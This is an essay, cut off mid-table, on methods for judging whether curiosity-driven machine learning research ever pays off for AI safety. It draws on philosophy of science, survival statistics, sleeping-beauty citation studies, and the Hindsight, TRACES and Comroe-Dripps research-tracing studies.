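# Judging when machine learning research has failed to pay off for safety

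## The dispute and four ways to score a payoff

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. It is a small part of machine learning, in which engineers train programs on data instead of writing the rules by hand. Most people in machine learning work out of curiosity or to make systems perform better, and now and then something they find helps with safety years later. People who fund or do research with safety in mind therefore have to decide whether to require an explanation, before a project begins, of how it will reduce the risks from AI, or to let researchers follow their curiosity.

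Evaluators in other fields call such a story a theory of change, which is an account of how the people behind a project expect to reach a long-term goal. Katarzyna Cieslik and Cees Leeuwis report that many donors in international development insist on one. AI safety researchers disagree about whether to demand one.

### The case for a story, and the case for curiosity

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in detail for starting from a theory of change. Their team works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. The team used to aim at reverse-engineering whole networks but has switched to work with more immediate uses. They propose that researchers on a focused project start from a theory of change, identify a problem that stands in the way, and then find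 a "proxy task", a test on today's models whose result would show progress on that problem. Researchers may also follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often about two weeks, but must then show that their findings achieve something on a proxy task, which they may choose after exploring.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to name a theory of change in advance for the biggest breakthroughs, and gave the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, likewise calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs", but adds that a field also needs ways to measure whether its work is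 any good.

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a writer who signs as technicalities modelled the unplanned help that safety gets from academics in neighbouring fields. The author estimated that this contribution was at least on the same order as that of effective altruism, the charitable movement that has paid for much deliberate safety work. The author was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable, but had little confidence in the particular figures, which came from a series of rough guesses.

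The opposing answer is that most undirected work never helps safety, and that people hear about the exceptions. Newton and Darwin are a poor sample because they are famous for curiosity that paid off, while naturalists who spent decades on a narrow subject and learned nothing of wider use are forgotten. Ngo also supports part of this case in *Defining alignment research*, writing that most machine learning research improves performance in some narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise very far, so it should count neither as work on making AI safe nor as work on making it generally more capable. Nanda's team concedes that basic science might have "heavier tails", meaning that a few enormous successes could carry most of its value. They still expect curiosity-driven work to be over-represented, because researchers enjoy it. They base this on their impression of the field, and admit in a footnote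 that the oversupply is hard to judge.

A compulsory story might not filter out the useless projects. In *What Just Happened?* (2026) Ngo argues that people can always rationalise a line of research as impactful, because the future could go many ways and they can focus on whichever suits them. One paper's answer to a questionnaire gives this worry some support. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) devised the questionnaire, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, to examine how a paper bears on existential risk, the risk of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. One question asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) the reply is that the paper "frames how any efforts to improve general capabilities should first consider safety". That may be a fair answer for a conceptual paper, but no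 later event could show it to be wrong. A proxy task can fail, so Nanda's version of the demand is harder to satisfy with words alone.

Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves call it "simplistic" to require every project to show that it reduces risk directly. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, including safety culture, the cost of safety features and the quality of monitoring tools. Requiring a direct link favours projects that fit a straight chain of cause and effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika would let researchers argue for indirect contributions and ask them to measure side effects.

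Some people object to curiosity because of the danger it may create, regardless of how often it succeeds. Another commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that curiosity was probably the main driver of AI progress until recently, and so of the danger. Nate Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, expects a mature science of AI to make AI systems more powerful long before it lets anyone solve alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals people intend.

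At least one grantmaker has judged a research direction separately from the researcher's way of working. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka, who backed a grant to Alex Turner for work on impact measures, which penalise an AI for disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought the direction very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems and endorsed only the way Turner went about research. Even so, he required that other people whose judgement he trusted be excited about the direction.

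A third answer is that the dispute cannot end until its parties say what counts as a payoff. Ngo gives two reasons to take this seriously. First, good research tends to link several subfields through connections that become clear only during the work, which makes it hard to sort by impact. Second, safety researchers disagree about which impacts are good. The harder they think alignment is, the more existing research looks useless or harmful to them. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a method's history and still disagree about whether it counts as a payoff.

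### What makes research undirected

Safety-directed research here means machine learning research that people do to make AI safer. Undirected research is machine learning research that people do out of curiosity or to improve general performance, without that aim. The distinction depends on people's motives, so it is a matter of degree.

A commenter on Ngo's post proposed defining alignment research by its goals, as whatever people do when they are primarily trying to make AI systems aligned. Ngo asked about researchers who simply want to understand how neural networks work. The commenter replied that research done purely out of curiosity belongs in a separate category, basic science, and that people usually just state their motives. Ngo then raised the case of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Ngo had talked with Olah and was confident that he cares about alignment, but could not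 tell whether Olah's motives were 10% interest in how neural networks work and 90% alignment, or the reverse. Someone who had only read Olah's papers would know even less, and Ngo doubted that anyone could meaningfully measure the split.

The commenter's point about stated motives is more useful for counting. A scorer can record the aim that authors stated at the time, in the paper or the grant application. Later statements are less reliable, because authors have every reason to remember a safety motive once their work has proved useful to safety. The scorer can put mixed cases like Olah's in a separate group and calculate the result with and without that group.

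Research motivated by safety can also fail to pay off for safety. People who wanted safer AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, and Ngo now regards that work mainly as an advance in capability. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), complains that the large majority of safety researchers choose easy problems over plausible bottlenecks. If Wentworth is even partly right, a funder can learn little from a low success rate for undirected work until somebody has scored safety-directed work in the same way.

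### Four rules and one project

A payoff is a contribution to making AI systems safer. Four rules for recognising one give quite different verdicts, as an invented project shows.

In 2016 Mara, a doctoral student, wants image classifiers to train faster, so she designs a module that compresses a network's internal activity into a few dozen numbers. Training speeds up, and other groups adopt the module. Colleagues hope that the numbers will also be readable, with one standing for fur and another for wheels, so that an inspector could check what a network has learned. The numbers turn out not to be readable, because two training runs on the same pictures produce unrelated sets of them. In 2019 a safety team reads about this, drops its plan to build a monitor on such numbers, and trains simple classifiers on the raw activity instead. In 2023 another group rebuilds the compression step with a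 different training objective and uses it to audit a language model before release. Meanwhile, Mara's module has let companies train stronger models some months sooner.

| Rule | Work counts as a payoff if | Mara's project |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-use rule | safety practice uses it in roughly its original form | Failure: no safety team ever runs her module |
| Descendant rule | safety practice uses it, or uses a later, altered version of the idea | Success, from the 2023 audit |
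| Guidance rule | safety practice uses it or an altered version, or its result, even a negative one, changed what safety researchers did | Success, from the change of plan in 2019 |
| Net-effect rule | safety is better off than it would have been without it, after subtracting any harm from added capability | Unclear |

Anything that passes the direct-use rule also passes the descendant rule, and anything that passes the descendant rule also passes the guidance rule. For the same set of projects, the success rate therefore stays the same or rises as a scorer moves down those three rows. But looser rules can give credit too easily. Every modern neural network method descends from backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a network's internal settings, so a descendant rule with no limit on the length of the chain would credit backpropagation with every success of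 those methods.

The guidance rule has a similar weakness, since almost any widely read paper changes what somebody does next. The rule should therefore require an identifiable decision that the research changed. Nanda's team, for example, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into components that people hope to interpret. The team made that research a lower priority after poor results on several practical tests. This work had a safety aim, but undirected research would change decisions in the same way. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list finding dead ends as one way research helps a field.

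The net-effect rule asks for a comparison with a world that nobody can observe. Let *B* be the safety benefit of a project and *H* the harm from the capability it adds, and let *b* and *h* be the shares of each that would have come about anyway. The net effect is

(1 − *b*)*B* − (1 − *h*)*H*.

If Mara's project has a benefit of 5 units, 40% of which would have arrived without her, and a harm of 8 units, half of which would have occurred without her, it scores 3 − 4 = −1 and is a failure. If three quarters of the harm would have occurred anyway, because other groups were close to the same speed-up, the same project scores 3 − 2 = +1 and is a success.

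Part of the comparison can be measured. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report how a method changes both a safety measure and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. They call the unwanted capability gains "capabilities externalities". One of their examples is pretraining, in which a network learns from a large body of data before it is adapted to a task. Pretraining makes models more robust to unusual or hostile inputs, but also more accurate in general. It would easily pass the direct-use rule, though its net effect is debatable.

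*Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks closely track general capability, and that it is difficult to predict which ones do. A better safety score may therefore reflect only a bigger model. Even after separating safety from capability, we would still have to guess *b* and *h*, because testing a model can't show what other researchers would have done.

### Papers, methods and subfields

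A hit rate is the share of a defined set of research items that paid off within a stated time, under a stated scoring rule. The items can be papers, methods or whole subfields, and this choice may matter more than the choice of rule.

Suppose that one paper in a hundred pays off, independently of the others. If a method counts as a hit when at least one of its 20 papers pays off, the hit rate for methods is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For subfields of 1,000 papers each, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Real papers in a subfield share ideas and tend to fail together, so the true rates for methods and subfields would be lower, but larger units would still have higher hit rates. A defender who says that every big subfield has helped safety and a critic who says that 99 papers in 100 did nothing could therefore be describing the same record.

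This also affects the search for counter-cases, lines of undirected research that people expected to help safety but that appear not to have helped. There may be hardly any among large subfields, however wasteful the research was. Even a single method can help with one task and not another. Nanda's team found sparse autoencoders disappointing for building classifiers that hold up on unfamiliar data, but useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

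The unit being judged should match the decision. A funder comparing grant applications is funding a few papers, or at most a method, so the near-certainty that something in the subfield will prove useful is no reason to pick one application over another. A government deciding whether to support a whole subfield should judge the subfield as a unit, but it should then weigh the ten or so useful papers against the cost of all thousand.

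Even with the rule and the unit settled, failures are hard to score. Lists of successes leave out forgotten work, so judging all research by them makes the success rate look too high (survivorship bias). An idea may return in altered form under another name, and a scorer looking for the original will record a failure. A negative result may have kept a safety team away from a bad plan without leaving a trace in any product. A payoff may also come late. Mara's project had not yet benefited safety in 2018, and a scorer who stopped then would have recorded a failure when the case was censored, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known.

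## How long to wait before calling research a failure

A scorer who waited until 2023 would have seen both payoffs from Mara's project. But people defending unproductive research can always ask for another year. Two philosophers of science debated this problem about scientific theories around 1970 and did not settle it.

### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing deadline

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that people should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its supporters agree not to give up, auxiliary hypotheses that they may change, and a plan for which problems to tackle next. Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* calls a programme progressing as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to correctly predict the return of a comet. A programme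 is degenerating if its supporters can only explain facts after chance or a rival has turned them up. Lakatos thought Marxists did this when they explained only afterwards why the first socialist revolution had happened in backward Russia.

By analogy, a line of machine learning research would be progressing towards safety as long as its supporters named uses in advance and some of those uses came about. It would be degenerating if they argued that results were useful for safety only after getting them.

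Lakatos held that a degenerating research programme can never be ruled out for good, because one that lags badly behind its rival may still make a comeback. He wrote that one can be "wise" only after the event. He thought it rational to work on either programme while the two compete, but he insisted that people record each one's score and display it publicly at all times.

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that a standard like Lakatos's has practical force only with a time limit, because without one nobody knows when to apply it. But a limit may condemn a programme that was about to recover, since what looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance. Any limit is therefore open to the complaint Lakatos himself had made against people who drop a theory at its first failed test: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

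According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos answered by separating appraisal from advice. On his view, philosophers can judge how a programme is doing but do not tell scientists or funders what to do about it, and people may stay with a degenerating programme if they admit its poor record. Feyerabend replied that this hardly differs from "anything goes". The encyclopedia compares Lakatos's position to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest them. Lakatos saw drafts of Feyerabend's argument during the last six years of his life, and in his surviving letters to Feyerabend he threatens to demolish him but offers no counterargument. One of the entry's two authors attempted an answer on Lakatos's behalf in 1976, but the entry still calls the matter "an open problem".

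One of Lakatos's appraisals went badly wrong. In 1974 his follower Urbach, with his active help, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, according to the encyclopedia, the Flynn effect reversed that comparison. Children and grandchildren were scoring far above their parents and grandparents, by margins that heredity could not explain. A funder who had acted on the 1974 judgment would have stopped funding the programme that later did better.

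For counting payoffs, appraisal is enough. A hit rate has a time limit in its definition, so "no payoff within ten years" stays true even if the payoff comes in year eleven, and the scorer can publish a twenty-year rate later. Feyerabend's objection matters more to the funder, who has to renew the grant or refuse, but refusing is less final than his dilemma suggests. Lakatos allowed that scientists might merely "shelve" a beaten programme, and other people can return to it later. When Nanda's team at DeepMind gives open-ended exploration about two weeks, the limit ends only that team's work, and anyone else can still pursue the idea. Knowing how likely the research still is to pay off helps the funder decide whether next year's money has a better use.

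### What silence does to the odds

Medical statisticians deal with censored cases whenever a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They plot a survival curve, which shows the share of patients still alive at each time after treatment. For research, the curve shows the share of items that have not yet paid off at each age, so a falling curve is good, unlike in medicine.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a scorer examines 200 invented methods, 100 from 2006 and 100 from 2016. Of the older methods, 4 paid off in their first ten years and 3 in their second ten. Of the younger ones, 6 paid off in their first ten. Dividing the 13 payoffs by 200 gives 6.5%, which is too low as a twenty-year rate because half the methods have had only ten years. A simplified version of the standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, takes the decades one at a time:

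- In the first decade 10 of 200 methods paid off, so 95% stayed silent.
- In the second decade the scorer can watch only the 96 older methods that were still silent when it began. Of these, 3 paid off, so 96.9% stayed silent.
- Multiplying the two shares gives 92%, so an estimated 8% of methods pay off within twenty years.

This approach uses data on each method from the whole period it has been observed. It also assumes that the younger methods will do about as well in their second decade as the older ones did, which is a shaky assumption because machine learning changed so much between 2006 and 2016.

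All patients die eventually, but many ideas never pay off. Statisticians have a tool for this too, the cure model, which they developed for diseases where some patients never relapse. Let *p* be the share of ideas that will ever pay off, and let *m* be the mean delay among those that do. In the simplest version, an idea that will pay off has the same chance of doing so in every year that it is still waiting. The share of all ideas still silent after *t* years is then 1 − *p* + *p*·e^(−*t*/*m*). This curve falls and then flattens out at 1 − *p*, the share of duds. The chance that an idea will still pay off after *t* silent years is

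*p*·e^(−*t*/*m*) / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^(−*t*/*m*)).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas will eventually pay off, with a mean delay of 10 years. After 10 years, about 37 of those 100 will not yet have paid off, and nothing will distinguish them from the 900 that never will. An idea that has not paid off by then therefore has a 37 in 937 chance, or 3.9%, of ever doing so. The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer mean delay, with the same initial chance of 10%.

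| Mean delay | After 5 silent years | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 10 years | 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| 30 years | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.4% |

A lack of safety benefits is evidence that research has failed, but weak evidence early on. If successful ideas take 10 years on average to improve safety, an idea that has not done so after five years still has more than half of its original chance of success. How long to wait also depends heavily on the assumed average delay. A funder who gives up once the chance of success falls to 1% would wait about 7 years if the average delay is 3 years, 24 years if it is 10, and 72 years if it is 30.

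A short record is also too little to tell which delay is right. If 10% of ideas ever pay off, with a mean delay of 10 years, about 4% will have done so after five years. If 26% ever pay off, with a mean delay of 30 years, the five-year figure is also about 4%, and the two cases give similar figures throughout those five years. But an idea that hasn't paid off by then has a 6% chance of still doing so in the first case and a 23% chance in the second. An optimist and a pessimist about undirected research could therefore both fit the same five years of data, and it would take a longer record to tell which of them is right.

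The constant yearly chance is also a simplification. Hardly any method reaches safety practice within months of publication, so a lack of uptake in the first year or two should count for less than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that somebody was trying to make the idea work. A careful scorer would check whether anyone was, because five years in which ten groups tested an idea and got nowhere are much stronger evidence of failure than five years in which nobody opened the paper.

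### Sleeping beauties

Nobody appears to have measured how long research takes, on average, to pay off for safety. The largest body of evidence on delay in science concerns citations, especially "sleeping beauties", papers that researchers ignore for years and then suddenly cite often. Works in Progress' *From the vault* traces the name to a 2004 study by Anthony van Raan, who used somewhat arbitrary thresholds and found that about 0.01% of papers published in a given year qualified.

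*Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) did away with the thresholds and gave a "beauty coefficient" to each of more than 22 million papers from over a century of natural and social science. The coefficient compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its count in the year of publication to its count in its best year. For each year up to the best one, it takes the line's value minus the actual count, divided by the actual count (or by 1 if the count is zero), and adds up the results. A paper whose citations grow by the same amount every year scores 0. A paper with no citations until it gets 20 ten years after publication scores 90, and it would score 390 if those 20 came after forty years instead.

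The scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so the data don't suggest a natural deadline. Many of the papers that woke did so more than 50 years after publication. One of the top fifteen, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of compressing data that is now routine in machine learning, woke in 2002 by Ke and colleagues' measure. Statisticians had already been using the technique for decades, so counting citations to the original paper would have missed a great deal of use.

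The same study also contains evidence against waiting. Among papers with a coefficient above zero, yearly citations had fallen below half their peak for about 90% of those in physics journals and 86% of those in the wider database. Of the rest, around 60% were cited most in the last year of the data, so their true peak may have come later. Ke and colleagues also excluded all papers that had never been cited. Filippo Radicchi, a co-author, told Nature (2015) that his guess for a paper still uncited after ten years was "zero citations forever".

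Later figures support him. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) found 330,189 physics papers from 1980 to 1994 that had no citations in their first ten years, excluding self-citations. Only 3 of them averaged at least five citations a year over the next ten years.

Van Raan also measured engineering and computer science, with a looser definition of sleep: at most one citation a year, on average, for ten years. Of 1,155,532 such papers, 367 (0.03%, or about one in 3,100) then averaged at least five citations a year for the next decade. The rates for physics and chemistry were similar. A funder looking at one neglected paper therefore has very poor odds, but in a subfield with 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one wakes would be about 27% if the papers were independent. The papers also predate modern machine learning, and van Raan's citation threshold for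 waking is high, so a paper that one safety team found useful and cited twice would still count as asleep.

His earlier work had found that, for deeply neglected papers, the chance of waking falls as a power law with the length of the sleep. A power law falls steeply at first and then more slowly, whereas the formula above falls by the same proportion every year. If safety payoffs behave the same way, the formula underestimates the chances of very old ideas.

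Some late awakenings may be luck. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists cite partly at random, and it produced a convincing sleeping beauty with no hidden merit. Ke and colleagues modeled chance differently, reshuffling the physics papers' real citations while keeping their order in time. The highest coefficient this produced was 30, while real papers reached the thousands. Chance might therefore explain mild cases, but the extreme ones seem to need another explanation.

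Sleeping beauties, papers that go largely uncited for years and then attract many citations, are often picked up by another field. For about 80% of the top 1,000, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of the friendships in a small social group. It went almost unnoticed for 30 years, until network scientists adopted his data as a standard test for programs that detect communities. Undirected research that helps safety is likewise taken up by people with a different problem from the original researchers, who wanted better performance, though the gap between the two groups is smaller. This is some reason to expect safety payoffs to take longer than ordinary citations within machine learning.

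A neglected paper can also start to attract citations after its subject gets a new name. Eugene Garfield wrote about "delayed recognition" in 1980. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that his article had only 10 citations by 2004, when van Raan published on the same phenomenon under the name "sleeping beauties". Garfield's article then gained 187 more, 141 of them from papers that also cited van Raan.

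Newer studies have looked for more cases of delayed recognition, but they don't give a delay figure for machine learning. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) looked for pairs of papers that researchers began to cite together only after a long gap, a method that comes closer to tracing how ideas combine. It found 1,196 pairs under strict criteria, with computer science among the main contributing fields, behind biochemistry and physics. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) counts the 1996 paper on the lasso, a way of fitting a model while discarding most of its variables, as a sleeping beauty of statistics. The lasso is now widely used in machine learning. But the review applies the label to papers with few citations in their first few years, so "sleeping beauty" can refer to a delay of a few years or of a century.

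The biggest doubt about these numbers is whether citations track use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) computed the beauty coefficient twice for each of 852,919 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The rank correlation between the two was 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Knowing that scientists noticed a paper late therefore tells us almost nothing about whether inventors did too. Use in AI safety could be just as weakly related to citations, and if so, no citation study can supply the value of *m*. The studies do show that very long delays happen and that they are rare among neglected papers.

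### Whether a fast field deserves a shorter wait

Machine learning has many researchers, and they can often test an idea in days, so a year without success may include more failed attempts than a decade without success did in Pearson's time. If that shortens the mean delay to 3 years, five years without success would cut a 10% chance to about 2%. A cut-off of 10 to 12 years, like the one seen in medicine, would then be long enough for more than 96% of the ideas that ever prove useful, compared with only about 30% if the mean delay were 30 years.

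Van Raan tested whether easier access to papers leaves fewer of them asleep. In his data, the yearly number of physics sleepers instead roughly doubled between the early 1980s and the early 1990s. The general trend was similar after adjusting for the growth of the literature, but it was statistically weak. This is limited evidence about machine learning today, because those years ended before most researchers could search for papers online.

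Faster research shortens the wait only if the idea just needed somebody to try it. Some ideas depend on faster chips, more data, or the kind of AI system that they could make safer. A method for auditing language models could not have improved safety before companies had language models that needed an audit, however quickly researchers worked. A lack of results before then is not evidence about whether the method works, so it is fair to count the waiting time only from when the method could be used.

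This gives a defender another excuse, because they can always claim that the right conditions are a few years off. Lakatos's demand for public scores suggests a remedy. The defender should write down in advance what the idea is waiting for, and accept that the waiting period starts when it arrives. The assumed delay makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose an idea as old as capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, started with a 10% chance of paying off and has gone nine years without doing so. Its chance would now be 0.6% if the mean delay is 3 years and 7.6% if it is 30.

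### Payoffs that arrive too late

Suppose that in 2022, a year before anyone used Mara's compression step for auditing, companies had stopped building the type of model it can audit. The 2023 audit would then have worked technically but protected nobody. A risk can also pass because another method has dealt with it, or because the harm has already happened.

Whether to count a payoff that arrives after the danger has passed depends on what the hit rate is for. A historian studying whether curiosity produces useful ideas can count it, but a funder trying to reduce a particular risk shouldn't. This is consistent with the net-effect rule, since the benefit is zero if the danger has gone. The same work may still help against a later risk, and people disagree about when any given risk will end, so it seems best to record the date of each payoff and let readers apply their own deadline.

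A deadline also changes the case for patience. The chance that an idea that hasn't paid off yet will do so within the next *d* years is its current chance of ever paying off times 1 − e^(−*d*/*m*), where *m* is the mean delay in years. For example, an idea might start with a 10% chance of paying off and go five years without doing so, with the risk due to end in another five. If the mean delay is 10 years, the idea now has a 6.3% chance of ever paying off and a 2.5% chance of doing so in time. If the mean delay is 30 years, the chance of ever paying off rises to 8.6%, but the chance of doing so in time drops to 1.3%. If good ideas take decades, there is more reason to expect an eventual payoff, but most payoffs would miss a deadline five years away.

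## Lists of successes traced backwards

People who don't want to wait decades for research to prove useful can start with a technology already in use, trace it back to the discoveries and inventions behind it, and sort these by the kind of research that produced them. Anyone who defends curiosity-driven research by listing useful discoveries is doing this informally. Two US government agencies did it formally in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions.

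### Twenty weapons and five inventions

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know what its weapons had gained from the money. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the results. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for science or technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked. They then asked the designers where each idea had come from, and asked the same question at each earlier source until they reached the originator.

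The teams called each step an event, meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. In one event, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked out how to find a satellite's orbit from a single pass overhead, using the changing frequency of its radio signal. The teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

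They classed 91% of the 710 events as technology, such as a new material or the first demonstration that a device could do a certain job. The other 9% were science, meaning theory or experiments about natural phenomena, and most of it addressed a practical problem. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported in the journal Science in 1967 that undirected science made up only 0.3% of the events, or about two.

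Isenson is more cautious in the final report. He warns that nobody can draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research, because the search went back only to 1945 and many of the important advances came earlier. He writes that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism or Ohm's law, those uses would "far outnumber" the recent events. Undirected research had also trained many of the engineers and supplied some of their instruments, but the teams counted neither as an event.

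The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of research with no practical mission, responded with a study of its own, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. Its researchers traced the histories of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, the magnetic ferrites then used in computer memory, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules so that chemists can study them. The histories began as early as the 1850s and ended when each innovation was first introduced. About 70% of the events they identified were "non-mission" research, done to understand something without special regard for its use. Such research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

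In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight. The foundation had an interest in the answer, but so did the Department of Defense, which had a research budget to defend and whose staff did much of the tracing for Hindsight.

Carelessness on Hindsight's part is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Two of its teams separately traced the origins of the same torpedo. One team studied almost 40% more events than the other, and its set included about 90% of the smaller one. The two sets were also very similar in who had funded the research and who had done it. People who follow the same rules can apparently get much the same answer, so the rules need a closer look.

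### How the rules produced the answers

The most famous difference is the window, the number of years the tracers looked back. Only 30% of the non-mission events in TRACES happened within 20 years of the innovation, compared with 62% of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission, and a 20-year window would have kept 21 of these. If the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented pattern, the window would have kept about 19 of them, and the non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to about 53%.

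Hindsight's window was even shorter for some weapons. The Bullpup missile went into production in 1958, so a search that stopped at 1945 covered only 13 years of its history. But the same calculation with a 10-year window still gives TRACES a non-mission share of about 48%, so window length explains only part of the gap between TRACES's 70% and Hindsight's 0.3%.

The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight's teams mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons and counted only what was new in them, so they left out any science already used in the previous version. TRACES covered inventions that were new to the world, so it could count everything that led to them.

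The two studies also sorted research differently. TRACES counted research as mission-oriented only if it served a specific application, so an engineer looking for better magnetic materials with no product in mind could count as doing non-mission research. Hindsight's teams would have called the same work technology. They had a detailed scheme for sorting events, whereas in TRACES each innovation's team classified its own events. The totals also depend on how finely the tracers divide history into events, since ten experiments towards one discovery can be counted as ten events or one.

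Defenders of Hindsight's 20-year window point out that the events it found cluster in the last few years before a weapon's development and become rarer further back, so a longer search might have added little. They also object that anyone who finds 20 years too short can ask for 30 or 50, until every technology counts as a success for Newton. That objection seems right, and Feyerabend's question about why one should not wait a little longer raises the same problem looking forward. The rarity of older events is weaker evidence, because the teams left out whatever the older equipment already contained and depended on people who searched "old files and their memories". Both would make old events scarce in the study, however important they had been.

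Uneven records can also favour one kind of research within the window. The team that traced Minuteman II found that companies readily supplied reports of their contributions because they had a profit motive. Government laboratories had often changed staff, and had less time and fewer records. Someone tracing an AI safety tool would have similar trouble with ideas that researchers shared in conversation.

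### Comroe and Dripps

The dispute soon reached medicine. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time "to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical researchers, thought it wrong to apply lessons from weapons to medicine. In 1976 they published their own study in Science, which remains a standard defence of basic research. Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010) answered a critic who had attacked their study in a panel discussion.

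*From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes how Comroe and Dripps traced medical advances back to earlier research. They asked 40 physicians for important advances in heart and lung medicine, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on them. They then listed 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" for the ten winners. Open-heart surgery, for example, needed blood typing, anticoagulants, anaesthesia and a machine to pump and oxygenate the blood. Finally, they examined about 4,000 articles and, with consultants' help, chose 529 as key.

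Comroe and Dripps classed 62% of the research in these articles as basic, and people usually quote that figure. But they counted any search for the mechanism behind an effect as basic, even when the researcher was trying to cure a disease. Basic research with no clinical aim made up only 37% of the total. They also sorted the articles by aim alone, counting an article as clinically aimed if its author mentioned an interest in a disease anywhere except in speculation at the end. By that test, 41% had no clinical aim. The 41% is the better figure for defending curiosity-driven research, because a search for mechanisms can be as directed as any other research.

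The result also varied widely between advances. Articles without a clinical aim made up 56% of the key articles on high blood pressure but 16% of those on preventing polio. If the specialists had voted differently, the overall figure could have been very different.

Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for newborn intensive care. They polled more than 1,700 health workers about the most important advances, and about 45% replied. One of the top choices was giving steroids to women at risk of early labour, which helps the baby's lungs mature.

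The attempt failed when the researchers had to decide which knowledge had been essential. Doctors had known about the steroids for years, but adopted them widely only after a statistical analysis combined the results of several trials. That made the statistical method essential too, and by the same reasoning much of engineering and mathematics would have to go on the list. A stricter definition was too narrow, because it made every advance seem to follow the same path from a basic discovery through animals to patients. The researchers also couldn't find a systematic way to choose the key papers. They concluded that the original study, as reported, was not "repeatable, reliable or valid".

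They then tried another method on five of the advances. They collected recent papers on each one, took the 5% of references that those papers cited most, and repeated this until they had four generations of papers, spanning 13 to 21 years. Then they sorted the papers by type of journal. In their summary, they reported that between 2% and 21% of the research underpinning the advances was basic, although one of their tables gives 23% for the oldest papers on steroids.

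Even this much lower figure depends on how the papers are counted. More than a third had appeared in journals that nobody had classified, and Grant and colleagues left them in the total. Without them, the share of basic research in the oldest generation of papers ranges from 3% for ultrasound imaging to 39% for replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps a premature baby's lungs from collapsing. For some advances, the share also rose as the search went further back. With the unclassified papers included, it was 8% in the newest generation of surfactant papers and 21% in the oldest, and a fifth generation might have raised it again. Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results.

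### A share of successes is not a success rate

Tracing successes backwards shows what share of them came from undirected research. Even if everyone agreed on the window, the cases and the definitions, this would not give a hit rate, which is the share of undirected research that succeeded.

In a hypothetical list of 20 successes, 14 came from undirected papers and 6 from directed ones, so undirected research supplied 70% of them, the same share as in TRACES. If there were 10,000 undirected papers and 200 directed ones in total, then 0.14% of the undirected papers and 3% of the directed ones led to a success. A directed paper was about 21 times as likely to lead to one, and undirected research supplied most of the successes only because there were 50 times as many undirected papers.

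The same 20 successes fit quite different histories:

| Undirected papers | Directed papers | Undirected hit rate | Directed hit rate |
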